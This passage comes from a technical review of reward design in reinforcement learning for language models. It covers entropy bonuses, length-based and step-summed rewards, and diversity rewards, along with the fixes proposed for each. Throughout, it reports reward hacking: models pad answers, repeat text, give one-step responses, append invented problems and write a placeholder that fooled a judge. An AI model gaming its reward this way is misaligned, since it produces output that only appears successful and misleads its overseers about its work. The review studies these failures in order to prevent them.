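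Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, uses a much looser restriction in a method called AEnt, which drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. Taken literally, that leaves about 100,000 tokens, and a 1% leak spread over them would yield 0.171 nats of entropy, compared with 0.175 over the full vocabulary. In a synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were, while the restricted bonus helped in both cases. In language model training with a constant coefficient for the restricted bonus, entropy still surged partway through, and the model repeated patterns of reasoning without scoring any higher.

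Shen also proves an upper limit on how much the ordinary bonus can reduce reward. The limit grows with the coefficient, the length of the response and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a coefficient of 0.002, a maximum of 3,072 tokens and one correct response, it is about 73, while a response can earn at most 1. The limit is therefore too high to show whether the bonus does harm. In Shen's experiments, the ordinary bonus at that coefficient did about as well as no bonus.

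### Controlling how much entropy there is

An ordinary entropy bonus always gives a higher reward for more entropy. SIREN's third part removes that incentive by penalising the squared difference between the current entropy and its value at the start of training, so a rise in entropy is penalised as much as an equal fall. Average accuracy was 46.1% with all three parts and 43.6% with the penalty alone. The latter was slightly below training with no bonus, although majority votes over several answers did improve.

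AEnt instead adjusts the entropy coefficient, much as soft actor-critic does in control problems. In one of Shen's settings, the target range for entropy was 0.15 to 0.24. Responses were shorter than with a constant coefficient, and the test score was similar.

Adaptive entropy regularization (AER), a method from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, combines an entropy target with a coefficient that varies by problem. The target is 40% of the starting entropy. The bonus applies only to problems that the model gets right less than 20% of the time, and is largest when every sampled answer is wrong. If one of eight sampled answers is right, for example, the problem gets 37.5% of the full coefficient.

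This applies the bonus where exploration is most needed, but also where the task reward does not counteract it. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the same, so GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. Apart from any penalty for drifting from the original model, only the entropy bonus then changes the policy on that problem, so the global target has to keep the noise from growing.

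The table shows average accuracy for each repair. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Repair | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Repaired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN (Jiang and colleagues) | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| TRE-P, competition mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| AEnt, first setting (Shen) | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
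| AER, 8-billion-parameter model (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |

In the first three rows, the ordinary bonus changed the score by less than half a point, and the repair added one or two points. Shen picked each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which inflates the scores in all three columns. AER's gain is much larger. However, in the same comparison, the Clip-Cov method reached 55.0% without rewarding entropy, by excluding from the update some of the tokens that would sharpen the policy most. Most of AER's gain may therefore come from preventing entropy collapse, which a designer can do without a bonus.

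Hu and colleagues use a method that resembles the skill rewards for robots in the previous section. During training, they add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the prompts. They reward entropy mildly on the original prompts and penalise it on the numbered ones, so that each number should lead to a confident but different line of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 57.92% to 62.08%. It isn't clear that the numbers caused the improvement, because penalising entropy could have helped by itself. They acknowledge that they didn't run the control that would settle this, in which every prompt gets the same number.

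### When longer reasoning counts as success

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, don't pay for entropy directly. They use it to decide which tokens to reinforce most. In GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage A, which says how far the response scored above or below its group's average. Cheng and colleagues replace it with

A + min(αH, |A|/2)

where H is the entropy at that token and α is 0.4. The second term in the brackets is a cap, which keeps the addition from turning a penalty into a reward.

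The training algorithm treats the entropy H as a fixed number, so the model isn't directly rewarded for becoming more random. Reinforcing a token also raises its probability, which lowers the entropy and makes the bonus smaller next time. Cheng and colleagues argue that this protects the method from the hacking seen in earlier work, where models repeated reasoning-like words because the reward counted them.

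This protection is incomplete. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. At a very uncertain token, the addition reaches its cap of 0.5, and the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. If a token appears equally often in right and wrong answers, training would normally have no net effect on its probability, but the addition makes it more likely. Cheng and colleagues found that sentences in which a model checks its own work tend to have high entropy. The method could therefore make such sentences more common whether or not they improve the answer.

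They report gains in pass@1 and pass@k, and longer responses with no increase in repetition. They say the method is meant to encourage longer and deeper chains of reasoning. Two other teams retested it with less success. Jiang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.5%, against 44.2% for their baseline. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured 40.7% against 43.9% for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and 46.3% against 46.0% on an 8-billion-parameter one. On both models, pass@32 was lower than with GRPO. Both teams were designing rival methods and may not have used the best settings for this one, but their results make the original gains look fragile.

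These comparisons don't hold length constant, and pass@k at a fixed k favours the model that writes more. If one model's answers are twice as long as another's, its 128 attempts use as many tokens as 256 attempts by the other. A fair test would give both models the same total number of tokens. Otherwise, a higher pass@k could reflect extra computation instead of better exploration.

Other results suggest that the extra length isn't necessary. AER's responses were shorter on average than the GRPO baseline's, even though AER had higher entropy and accuracy. Shen's adaptive coefficient also shortened responses with little change in the score.

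An example from Jiang and colleagues shows that a longer answer can prove little. Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is in Alice's set. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's set. Her set is 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, so the correct answer is 55. The baseline model answered 66 using 1,043 tokens, and the SIREN model answered 55 using 1,987. Jiang and colleagues present the SIREN response as an example of structured reasoning and step-by-step verification.

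But the SIREN model's set wrongly had 1 and 3 in place of 4, which happens to give the same total. When the model checked its set, it counted 2,017 sets instead of 2,024. It tried another set, got 2,017 again, and went back to 55. An automatic check of the final answer would give this response full reward, and training would reinforce all of it, including the failed checks.

### Uncertain wording and certain answers

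Taricco's review warns that a model rewarded for entropy may stay uncertain about unimportant things while being overconfident in its answer. Testing this requires measuring calibration, which means checking, for example, whether the answers the model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

A reward for correct answers doesn't produce calibration by itself. Suppose a model has narrowed a problem down to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time in such cases. It gets the most reward by always giving the first answer, which means acting with complete confidence. An entropy bonus on the answer reduces this confidence, but would reach the correct level only by luck. With a coefficient α of 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. Matching the true 60% would take an α of about 0.49, while a problem with odds of 90 to 10 would need about 0.36, so no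 single coefficient calibrates both.

Some of the repairs could make Taricco's scenario more likely. A controller that targets a level of average entropy doesn't measure which tokens supply it. The first section's 200-token solution, with its 100 choices between synonyms, averages 0.347 nats per token. That is above the target band of Shen's controller, so the controller would reduce the bonus even if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. SIREN's restriction to the most uncertain positions might not help, because those positions can include choices between synonyms.

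Huang and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the next token, but not whether its confidence in the final answer was justified. On competition mathematics, the average probability of the top token was about 0.99 without a bonus and 0.92 with TRE-P.

Jiang and colleagues report both average accuracy and the accuracy of a majority vote, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much the answers vary. If a model always gave the same answer to a problem, voting couldn't improve its score. Voting added 4.5 points with no bonus, 4.7 with the ordinary bonus and 8.5 with SIREN. So SIREN's extra entropy probably varied the final answers and not just the wording, which is weak evidence against Taricco's claim. But a model can vary its answers and still be badly calibrated. Measuring calibration would require grouping problems by how often the model gives its most common answer, then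 checking how often that answer is right in each group. Taricco's claim remains plausible but unproven until someone compares those figures with and without the bonus.

### A gain from entropy alone

One result seems to contradict the case against entropy bonuses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only the entropy term, and no reward for correct answers, raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 27 points.

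This probably has more to do with how the untrained model presents its answers than with exploration. A model that can solve a problem may still be marked wrong because it rambles or doesn't put the answer where the checker looks for it, so almost any training that disrupts those habits may raise the score. Published scores for the untrained model vary enough to allow for a large effect of this kind. On MATH500, Jiang and colleagues measured 35.3% and Shen measured 58.4%. The 23-point difference must come from how they tested the model, such as the prompt or the sampling settings. In Jiang and colleagues' test, a majority vote over eight answers scored 59.4%, so the untrained model was already producing many of the right answers.

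## Language models: rewards for long reasoning that produce padding

An entropy bonus can have the side effect of making a language model write more. Other training rewards encourage length more directly, often because researchers hope that a model will reason better if it reasons for longer. A designer might reward long answers, add up a score for every step of a solution, or train a reward model on human preferences that happen to favour long answers. In each case, the model can increase its reward by padding its answer with text that doesn't help solve the problem.

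### Rewarding wrong answers for being long

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted models to reason for longer when they were unlikely to find the answer. Their "cosine reward" depends on whether the final answer is right and on the length of the response. Right answers always earn more than wrong ones. Shorter right answers earn more than longer ones, but longer wrong answers lose less than shorter ones. For a response of L tokens with a limit of M tokens, the reward is

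b + ½ (a − b)(1 + cos(πL/M))

which moves smoothly from a for an empty response to b for one at the limit. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix has these endpoints the wrong way round, so this version follows the paper's definitions.) Right and wrong answers have their own values of a and b, and a response that hits the limit gets a separate penalty.

In one tested setting, the reward for a right answer falls from 6 to 5 as length increases, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. Suppose a model pads its responses from a quarter of the length limit to three quarters without changing any final answer. The reward for each wrong answer rises by about 7.1, from about −8.5 to about −1.5, while the reward for each right answer falls by only about 0.7. Padding therefore raises the average reward on any problem that the model gets right less than about 91% of the time. Solving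 the problem would raise the reward more, but a model that can't solve it can still gain by padding.

Yeo and colleagues saw this happen with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that they had first trained on examples of long reasoning. After enough training, it lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure towards length was stronger when training accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts.

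Their fix penalises every token in a run of N tokens that repeats an earlier run in the response. This worked better than one penalty for the whole response, presumably because the model gets more precise feedback. The model trained with the penalty gave shorter responses and scored higher on the test benchmarks than the model trained without it. But the penalty applies only to exact repeats, so a model could still restate a step in new words. It also penalises legitimate repetition, such as copying out an equation before using it.

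The cosine reward did keep length and training accuracy steadier than a plain reward for right answers, probably because it gives long right answers slightly less reward than short ones. When Yeo and colleagues instead made the reward for a right answer rise from 0 at zero length to 10 at the length limit, responses grew much longer and the model became less able to finish within the limit.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model, describes a version of the same reward. Responses gradually became longer during training, which the report suggests reflects more thorough reasoning. That may be right, but the reward also gives longer wrong answers a higher score, whatever the extra text contains, so the increase alone isn't evidence of better reasoning.

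### Adding up scores for steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating whether the reasoning is correct so far. This gives the model being trained more detailed feedback than a single reward for the final answer. But reinforcement learning normally adds the step rewards together, so a solution with more steps can earn more even if the extra steps are useless.

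If step scores are added together, a proof with five steps that each score 0.9 earns 4.5. Padding it to 20 steps with the same score per step raises the total to 18. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined step scores with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer. At those weights, the padded solution would earn 18 even with a wrong answer, more than the 9.5 for a five-step solution with the right one.

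This can happen even when the scores are accurate, because an unnecessary step can be correct. Low scores don't prevent it either, because any positive score increases the sum. Gao and colleagues show a response to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence that begins with sensible steps scoring above 0.9, then continues with steps that contain only a word or an emoji. The process reward model gave some of these as little as 0.12, but the response still received 146.42 in total.

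They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6% after training with only a reward for right answers. When they added the step scores, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and performance got much worse in later passes.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the final answer. Adding up the differences cancels every score except the first, so the total doesn't depend on the number of steps.

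The table compares these with a sum, an average and a minimum. The last column adds 15 nonsense steps that score 0.12 each.

| Method | 5 steps at 0.9 | 20 steps at 0.9 | 5 steps at 0.9 and 15 at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 6.3 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −5.7 |

In these examples, padding raises the reward only when the step scores are summed, but it can also raise an average if it scores higher than the rest of the solution. Fifteen extra steps at 0.98 would raise the average from 0.9 to 0.96. A fixed penalty per step has a similar weakness, because a repeated step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total if the penalty is 0.5. Gao and colleagues tested averaging and a length penalty on solutions they had padded, and found that both could still give the padded version a higher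 reward than the original.

With Clip and Delta together, the small model reached 31.4%, less than a point above its score when rewarded only for right answers. Across six models, adding the repaired step scores changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely next token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled. So the repairs prevented the damage, but the step scores added little useful information beyond the check on the final answer.

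### Using the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) score a solution by its worst step. This makes sense for a proof, where one false step can ruin the whole argument. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that gives low-scoring steps more weight.

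A nine-step response from a real training run illustrates the difference. Its first three steps plan the solution, and the other six try to carry it out but contain errors. The scores add up to 2.54, but the three planning steps alone would have earned 2.71. When the scores are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead makes all nine steps less likely, the first faulty step most of all.

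In the experiments, training with a sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with a minimum performed about as well as training on right answers and needed only around 30% as many updates.

But rewarding the minimum step score encourages a model to write too little. In the nine-step example, the worst planning step scored 0.75 and the worst step overall scored −0.70, so a model that couldn't finish the solution would have received a higher reward by stopping after the plan. Even in a sound solution, each additional step adds another chance of a low score. If step scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.5 for one step and about 0.17 for five.

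Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found models that gamed the step scores with responses of one step or none. To prevent the one-step responses, they changed the baseline they compare each response with. Mixing in about 10% of rewards for correct final answers reduced gaming further and produced their best model.

Checking the final answer doesn't eliminate padding, though. They also found that training could collapse within five updates when the checker accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct.

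### Reward models that prefer long answers

People often prefer the longer of two answers because it is more complete, and a reward model trained on their preferences may learn to reward length itself, even if no one intends it to.

Reward models are usually trained so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts how often people choose one over the other. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens. The reward difference is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the predicted reward grows linearly with length, an answer with 1,000 extra tokens gains about 4.1, as though people would choose it 98% of the time. The policy can collect this reward even if nobody compared answers that differed so much in length.

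Researchers have known about this bias for years, but it persists. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one meant to be independent of it, and uses only the second to train the policy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list verbosity as an example of what they call the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model exaggerates superficial features associated with high scores. They argue that a reward model has to compress many human standards into one number, and that easily measured features such as length tend to remain after the compression. Extra text is also easier to produce than better reasoning. Their framework organises existing findings rather than reporting a new test, but it fits the cases in which the reward comes from a learned model.

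### A query rewriter with a 30-token limit

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case in a working product, a language model at TikTok that rewrites a user's search query based on the last video the user watched. The company's relevance model scores how well the new query matches videos that users tend to click on and videos that they tend to ignore. The reward is roughly the score for the clicked videos divided by the score for the ignored ones.

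During a pilot, the rewriter learned to add clauses naming several things the user might be looking for. The relevance model scores texts slightly higher when they share words, and the clicked videos typically covered a wider range of interests than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised the scores of the clicked videos more.

The length limit hid part of the problem. The system cut off each rewrite at 30 tokens and scored only the text up to that point, because the live search system would use only that text. A rewrite that reached the limit could still earn a normal reward, so the reward didn't fall as more rewrites were cut off. All reward-based measures were still improving when separate monitors showed that average length was rising and many more rewrites were reaching the limit.

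Wen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by

min(25/L, 1)^0.05

where L is the length in tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the limit had cut off the rewrite. Even a rewrite that used all 30 tokens and ran over would lose less than 3% of its reward. To test the penalty, they trained two models on the same week of data, one with it and one without. Average length fell from 27.56 tokens to 22.89, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%.

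Such a small penalty may have had such a large effect because the algorithm samples 30 rewrites for each query and learns mainly from comparisons between the two best and the two worst. If many candidates have similar rewards, a difference of 3% can decide which ones it uses.

The average score for clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394. This is a little surprising, since the extra clauses were thought to raise that score. Perhaps a short, complete query matches the videos better than a longer one that stops mid-phrase. However, the test covers one pair of models and one week, and the scores come from the same relevance model whose bias contributed to the problem. The test shows that the penalty reduced length without lowering those scores, but not that users got better results.

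### Padding with predictable text

A bonus for predictable text, which is close to the opposite of an entropy bonus, can also produce padding. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) produced it this way in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*.

The researchers were trying to fix a different form of gaming. Each prompt in their training data contains a request and one or more constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for meeting the constraints nearly doubled the share of prompts on which it met them, but its responses became much shorter and worse.

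As a first attempt at a repair, they added a bonus for text that the original model would have considered likely as an answer to the request alone. The bonus was

0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token)

and the model received it only if it met at least one constraint. A response that ignored the request should look unlikely and earn a smaller bonus.

A model can easily raise this average by repeating itself, because text it has just seen is easy to predict. Suppose a response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, for a bonus of about 0.022. If the model adds 1,200 repetitive tokens with an average of −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45 and the bonus to about 0.064. Padding raises the bonus even though the formula divides by length, because the added tokens have a higher average log-probability than the original ones. Averaging step scores has the same weakness.

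The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| With the final repair, CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
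| CALIF without its upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF without its lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |

Adding the likelihood bonus to the constraint reward increased length elevenfold and lowered the quality rating from 2.16 to 1.91. The resulting model wrote more than three times as much as the original model and had half its quality rating, though the constraint reward had caused most of that drop. The padding was highly repetitive, with 17.7% of two-token sequences unique, compared with 71.3% for the original model.

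The bonus was capped at 0.1, whereas a response that met every constraint earned 1. A small bonus can still matter a lot under GRPO, the training algorithm used, because if all the responses to a prompt meet the same number of constraints, the bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces.

CALIF replaces the rising bonus with a target range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both calculated with the constraints left out of the prompt, set the lower and upper limits of the range. A response inside the range gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets any constraint, so making it more predictable within the range doesn't increase its reward. A response below the range gets only the constraint reward, and one above it gets no reward.

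The two limits prevent different problems. Without the upper limit, responses became longer and quality fell. When the lower limit was removed, the model went back to very short responses that met the constraints but barely answered the request. A designer who watched only for excessive length would have missed this second problem. CALIF also gave up about two thirds of the improvement in meeting constraints that the unrepaired reward had produced. Some of that improvement was probably worth little, because it came from responses that left out the substance of the answer.

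### Longer responses without gaming

Responses can also become longer when length isn't rewarded. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and no reward for length. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, at some points to nearly zero, because many responses were cut off at the limit. The extra length was reducing the reward by then, so this doesn't count as gaming.

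Such growth may come from the way a training algorithm averages over tokens. Standard GRPO divides by the length of the response, so a wrong answer that scores one unit below its group's average receives a push of −1/500 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −1/5,000 if it has 5,000. Training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers can become longer even though extra length earns no reward. Liu and colleagues described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Cheng, Qiao and colleagues guard against it by dividing their baseline by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

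Yeo and colleagues also trained a model starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its response length fell early in training and then rose again. They suggest that the rise came from the training penalty for departing from the original model, which pulled responses back towards their former length, and not from the model learning to reason at greater length. Response length never exceeded its starting value, and the model became more similar to the original as length recovered.

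Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4% in that run, while words such as "wait" and "recheck" became no more common. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, as with training on entropy alone, but the improvement didn't depend on responses becoming longer than they were at the start.

There is also some evidence that long reasoning helps. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate either long or short solutions. On MATH-500, the model trained on long solutions passed 70% and was still improving, while the one trained on short solutions levelled off below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the long-solution model's score and almost nothing to the other's. However, the long and short solutions came from different teacher models, so the long ones may have been better in other ways.

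Another of their comparisons suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. They built one set of long solutions by prompting a model to plan, solve and reflect in separate stages, and took another set from a model that already reasoned at length. After reinforcement learning, a model first trained to imitate the staged solutions scored 52.4% on MATH-500, and one first trained to imitate the other set scored 59.4%.

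To tell padding from useful reasoning, a designer therefore has to check whether the extra text raises the training reward and whether it raises accuracy. If it raises the reward but not accuracy, the model is gaming the reward. If it raises neither, the cause is probably the training algorithm. If it raises accuracy, the extra text may be worth generating, even if the reward also favors length.

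### What a length penalty can cost

A simple length penalty lowers the reward for useful and useless text alike. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1. If 4,000 extra tokens raise the chance of solving a hard problem from 10% to 30%, they add 0.2 to the expected reward but subtract 0.4, so the best policy under this reward is to give up early. On an easy problem, where the extra tokens don't make a right answer more likely, the same penalty removes only padding.

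In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, a model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens did better than one with a limit of about 4,000, so a tight limit can reduce accuracy. But the 8,000-token model also did better than one with a limit of about 16,000. All three had the same number of training examples, and the researchers suspect that a model needs more training to make good use of a longer limit.

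They also varied the discount factor on the reward for the final answer. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 tokens before the end of the response gets less than 1% of the credit for a right answer. This favours quick success, much as a severe length penalty would. The model scored 50.4% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it scored 57.8% with no discount and 47.9% with a factor of 0.99.

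The discounted model gave up on approaches quickly and used "alternatively" more often. In the earlier experiment, the word had become less frequent when the model repeated itself, so neither a high nor a low count reliably indicates good reasoning.

These results show that pressure towards short answers can do harm, but they don't measure how much harm an ordinary length penalty does, because limits and discounts also change other parts of training. Wen and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty, but on search queries of fewer than 30 tokens, which involve little reasoning to lose. Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty made responses shorter and more accurate, probably because it targets text that is unlikely to be useful instead of every token.

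## Language models: a diversity reward that produced irrelevant problems

A language model can earn a diversity reward by including different irrelevant text in each answer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for solving school arithmetic problems and for varying its answers. The model learned to solve the problem it was given and then add a second problem that nobody had asked about.

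### Diversity as a volume

Diversity quality optimization (DQO) samples a group of answers to each prompt. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each answer into a vector of length 1. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

DQO puts the similarities between all the answers into a matrix, L, and measures diversity by the determinant of L. The determinant equals the square of the volume that the answers' vectors span. For two answers with similarity c, it is 1 − c², the squared area of the parallelogram their vectors form. That area is largest when the vectors are at right angles and close to zero when they point in nearly the same direction.

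The basic objective for a group of answers is

sum of their rewards + α ln det(L)

where α sets the weight of diversity. (There is also the usual penalty for departing from the original model.) If two answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which would wreck training. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They also give each answer credit only for what it adds to the group, by comparing the determinant with and without it. The bonus for answer i is α times

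ln [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix for the other answers, with an identity matrix of matching size.

For two answers, this equals ln((4 − c²)/2). Two ordinary solutions to the same arithmetic problem might have a similarity of 0.95, which gives each a bonus of 0.437 with α at 1. If adding unrelated text to one of them lowers the similarity to 0.2, each bonus rises by about 0.25 to 0.683, and the answer to the problem is still correct.

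The gain can be larger in a group of four, the size Chen and colleagues normally used. An answer identical to the other three gets 0.223, and one unrelated to all of them gets ln 2, or 0.693. No answer can get more than ln 2 in a group of any size, although the paper proves only a looser limit that grows with the group. So with α at 1, varying an answer in a group of four can add at most 0.47 to its reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, a model can't increase its total reward by giving up correctness for diversity, but it can by adding irrelevant text to a correct answer.

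### The coins and the dog

The model behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Chen and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. In one example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins, and the model must find the total. It correctly works out 40 silver coins and a total of 110, then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts to solve it.

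The check on the final answer doesn't penalise the second question, and the diversity bonus rewards it. Everything after the first answer is also idle by the first section's test for idle randomness, because deleting it would leave the total at 110. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, as the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does, wouldn't help, because this answer is correct.

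To fix this, Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt. A question about powers of 5 has little to do with Gretchen's coins, so it should lower the similarity and therefore the bonus.

The model got around this by adding problems that resembled the prompt. One prompt is a problem about how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and office breaks over five days. The model correctly answers 5 hours, then invents a problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a walk for every meal it eats. The model gets this second problem wrong, or at least ignores one of the conditions it made up.

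Some invented numbers show why the repair fails. Suppose an ordinary solution has a similarity of 0.9 to the prompt and 0.95 to the other answer in a group of two. Its bonus is its similarity to the prompt times a diversity term, 0.9 × 0.437, or 0.39. Adding the powers of 5 might reduce the similarities to 0.3 and 0.2, which would lower the bonus to 0.20. But adding a problem about Bobby's dog might reduce them only to 0.8 and 0.6, which would raise the bonus to 0.48. Extra text raises the bonus if it multiplies the diversity term by more than it divides the similarity to the prompt. The dog problem multiplies the diversity term by about 1.37 and divides the similarity to the prompt by only about 1.13.

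The dog response also ends with a second marked answer, 14 minutes. If it earned the reward for a correct answer, the checker must have accepted the first marked answer and ignored the second. A stricter checker would have rejected this response but not the one about the coins, which has only one marked answer.

Chen and colleagues give these two examples without saying how often the model behaved this way, how large α was, or what happened to accuracy in those runs. The examples are good evidence that the gaming can happen and can continue after a reasonable fix, but they don't show how common it is.

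### A reward that reads the whole response

The successful fix replaced the answer check with a reward model, which scores the whole response. An irrelevant problem about a dog can now lower that score by more than it raises the diversity reward. Chen and colleagues report that the behaviour doesn't occur with reward models, but they give no figures for this either.

This protection depends on α. If adding the second problem lowers the reward model's score by 0.3 and raises the diversity term by 0.25, the total reward falls when α is 1 but rises when α is 2.

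A reward model can also overrate a convincing solution with a wrong answer, which an exact check would reject. Many reward models favour long responses too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes another diversity method, MoDA, used a reward model from the same family as Chen and colleagues' and found that it tended to favour verbose responses. One model trained with it, based on the open model GLM-4-9B, learned to begin its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...". Removing these raised its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended prompts, from 2.74 to 3.30. The original model scored 4.14, so the preambles explain only part of the loss.

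*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes reward gaming by a model trained to propose research ideas without a diversity reward. A language model judged whether each proposal matched the idea in a published abstract. The trained model sometimes wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the idea in its own reasoning, compared that with the abstract and gave full reward. Other proposals were too long, too vague to be useful, or so specific that they were irrelevant.

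When this simple judge accepted an idea, human experts agreed 85% of the time. Salimi and colleagues replaced it with a panel of three language-model agents that debated each idea, and agreement rose to 100%. But they had compared many versions of the judge on the same 177 examples, so the 100% figure is probably too high.

The reward model also makes Chen and colleagues' own results harder to interpret. On tasks without a single right answer, the same kind of model supplies both the training reward and the quality score, as in the helpfulness test of TRE. Chen and colleagues did ask people to compare responses to 18 prompts, and the average rating favoured DQO on 17 and was even on the other. But they asked only which model's responses were more diverse, so an irrelevant second problem would have counted in DQO's favour.

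GSM8K doesn't have this problem, because its answers can be checked after training even if a reward model provided the training signal.

### How strong a bonus the model can take

Like α, the weight γ on the identity matrix affects how strongly DQO rewards diversity. It is normally 1, and lowering it makes the bonus much more sensitive to similar answers. For the earlier pair of answers, reducing the similarity from 0.95 to 0.2 raises the bonus by 0.25 when γ is 1, 0.49 when it is 0.5 and 1.34 when it is 0.1. Chen and colleagues divide the reward model's scores by roughly the highest score seen, so a bonus difference above 1 can outweigh most differences in quality.

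The table shows their GSM8K results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, ordered by that calculated gain multiplied by α. Distinct-1 is the share of unique words across ten responses, so a higher figure means a more varied vocabulary.

| α | γ | Calculated gain from unrelated text | Distinct-1 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 0 | 0.09 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
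| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 78.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.16 | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.23 | 73.3% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.67 | 0.38 | 63.5% | 91.3% |

With γ at 1, even an α of 5 did no visible harm. Responses became more varied, accuracy held, and the model solved more problems at least once in ten attempts, so some of the variety was clearly useful. Reducing γ to 0.1 with α at 2 cut pass@1 from 76.7% to 63.5%. The calculated gain is only a rough guide to accuracy, since gains of 1.23 and 1.34 came with accuracies more than four points apart. Some of that gap may be noise, because an α of 0.5 gave a pass@1 of 74.6%, lower than with either no bonus or a larger one, but noise is much less likely to explain the 13-point drop.

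Pass@10 can hide the damage. In the last row it was 91.3%, still higher than with no bonus, so a designer who watched only diversity and pass@10 would have judged this model an improvement.

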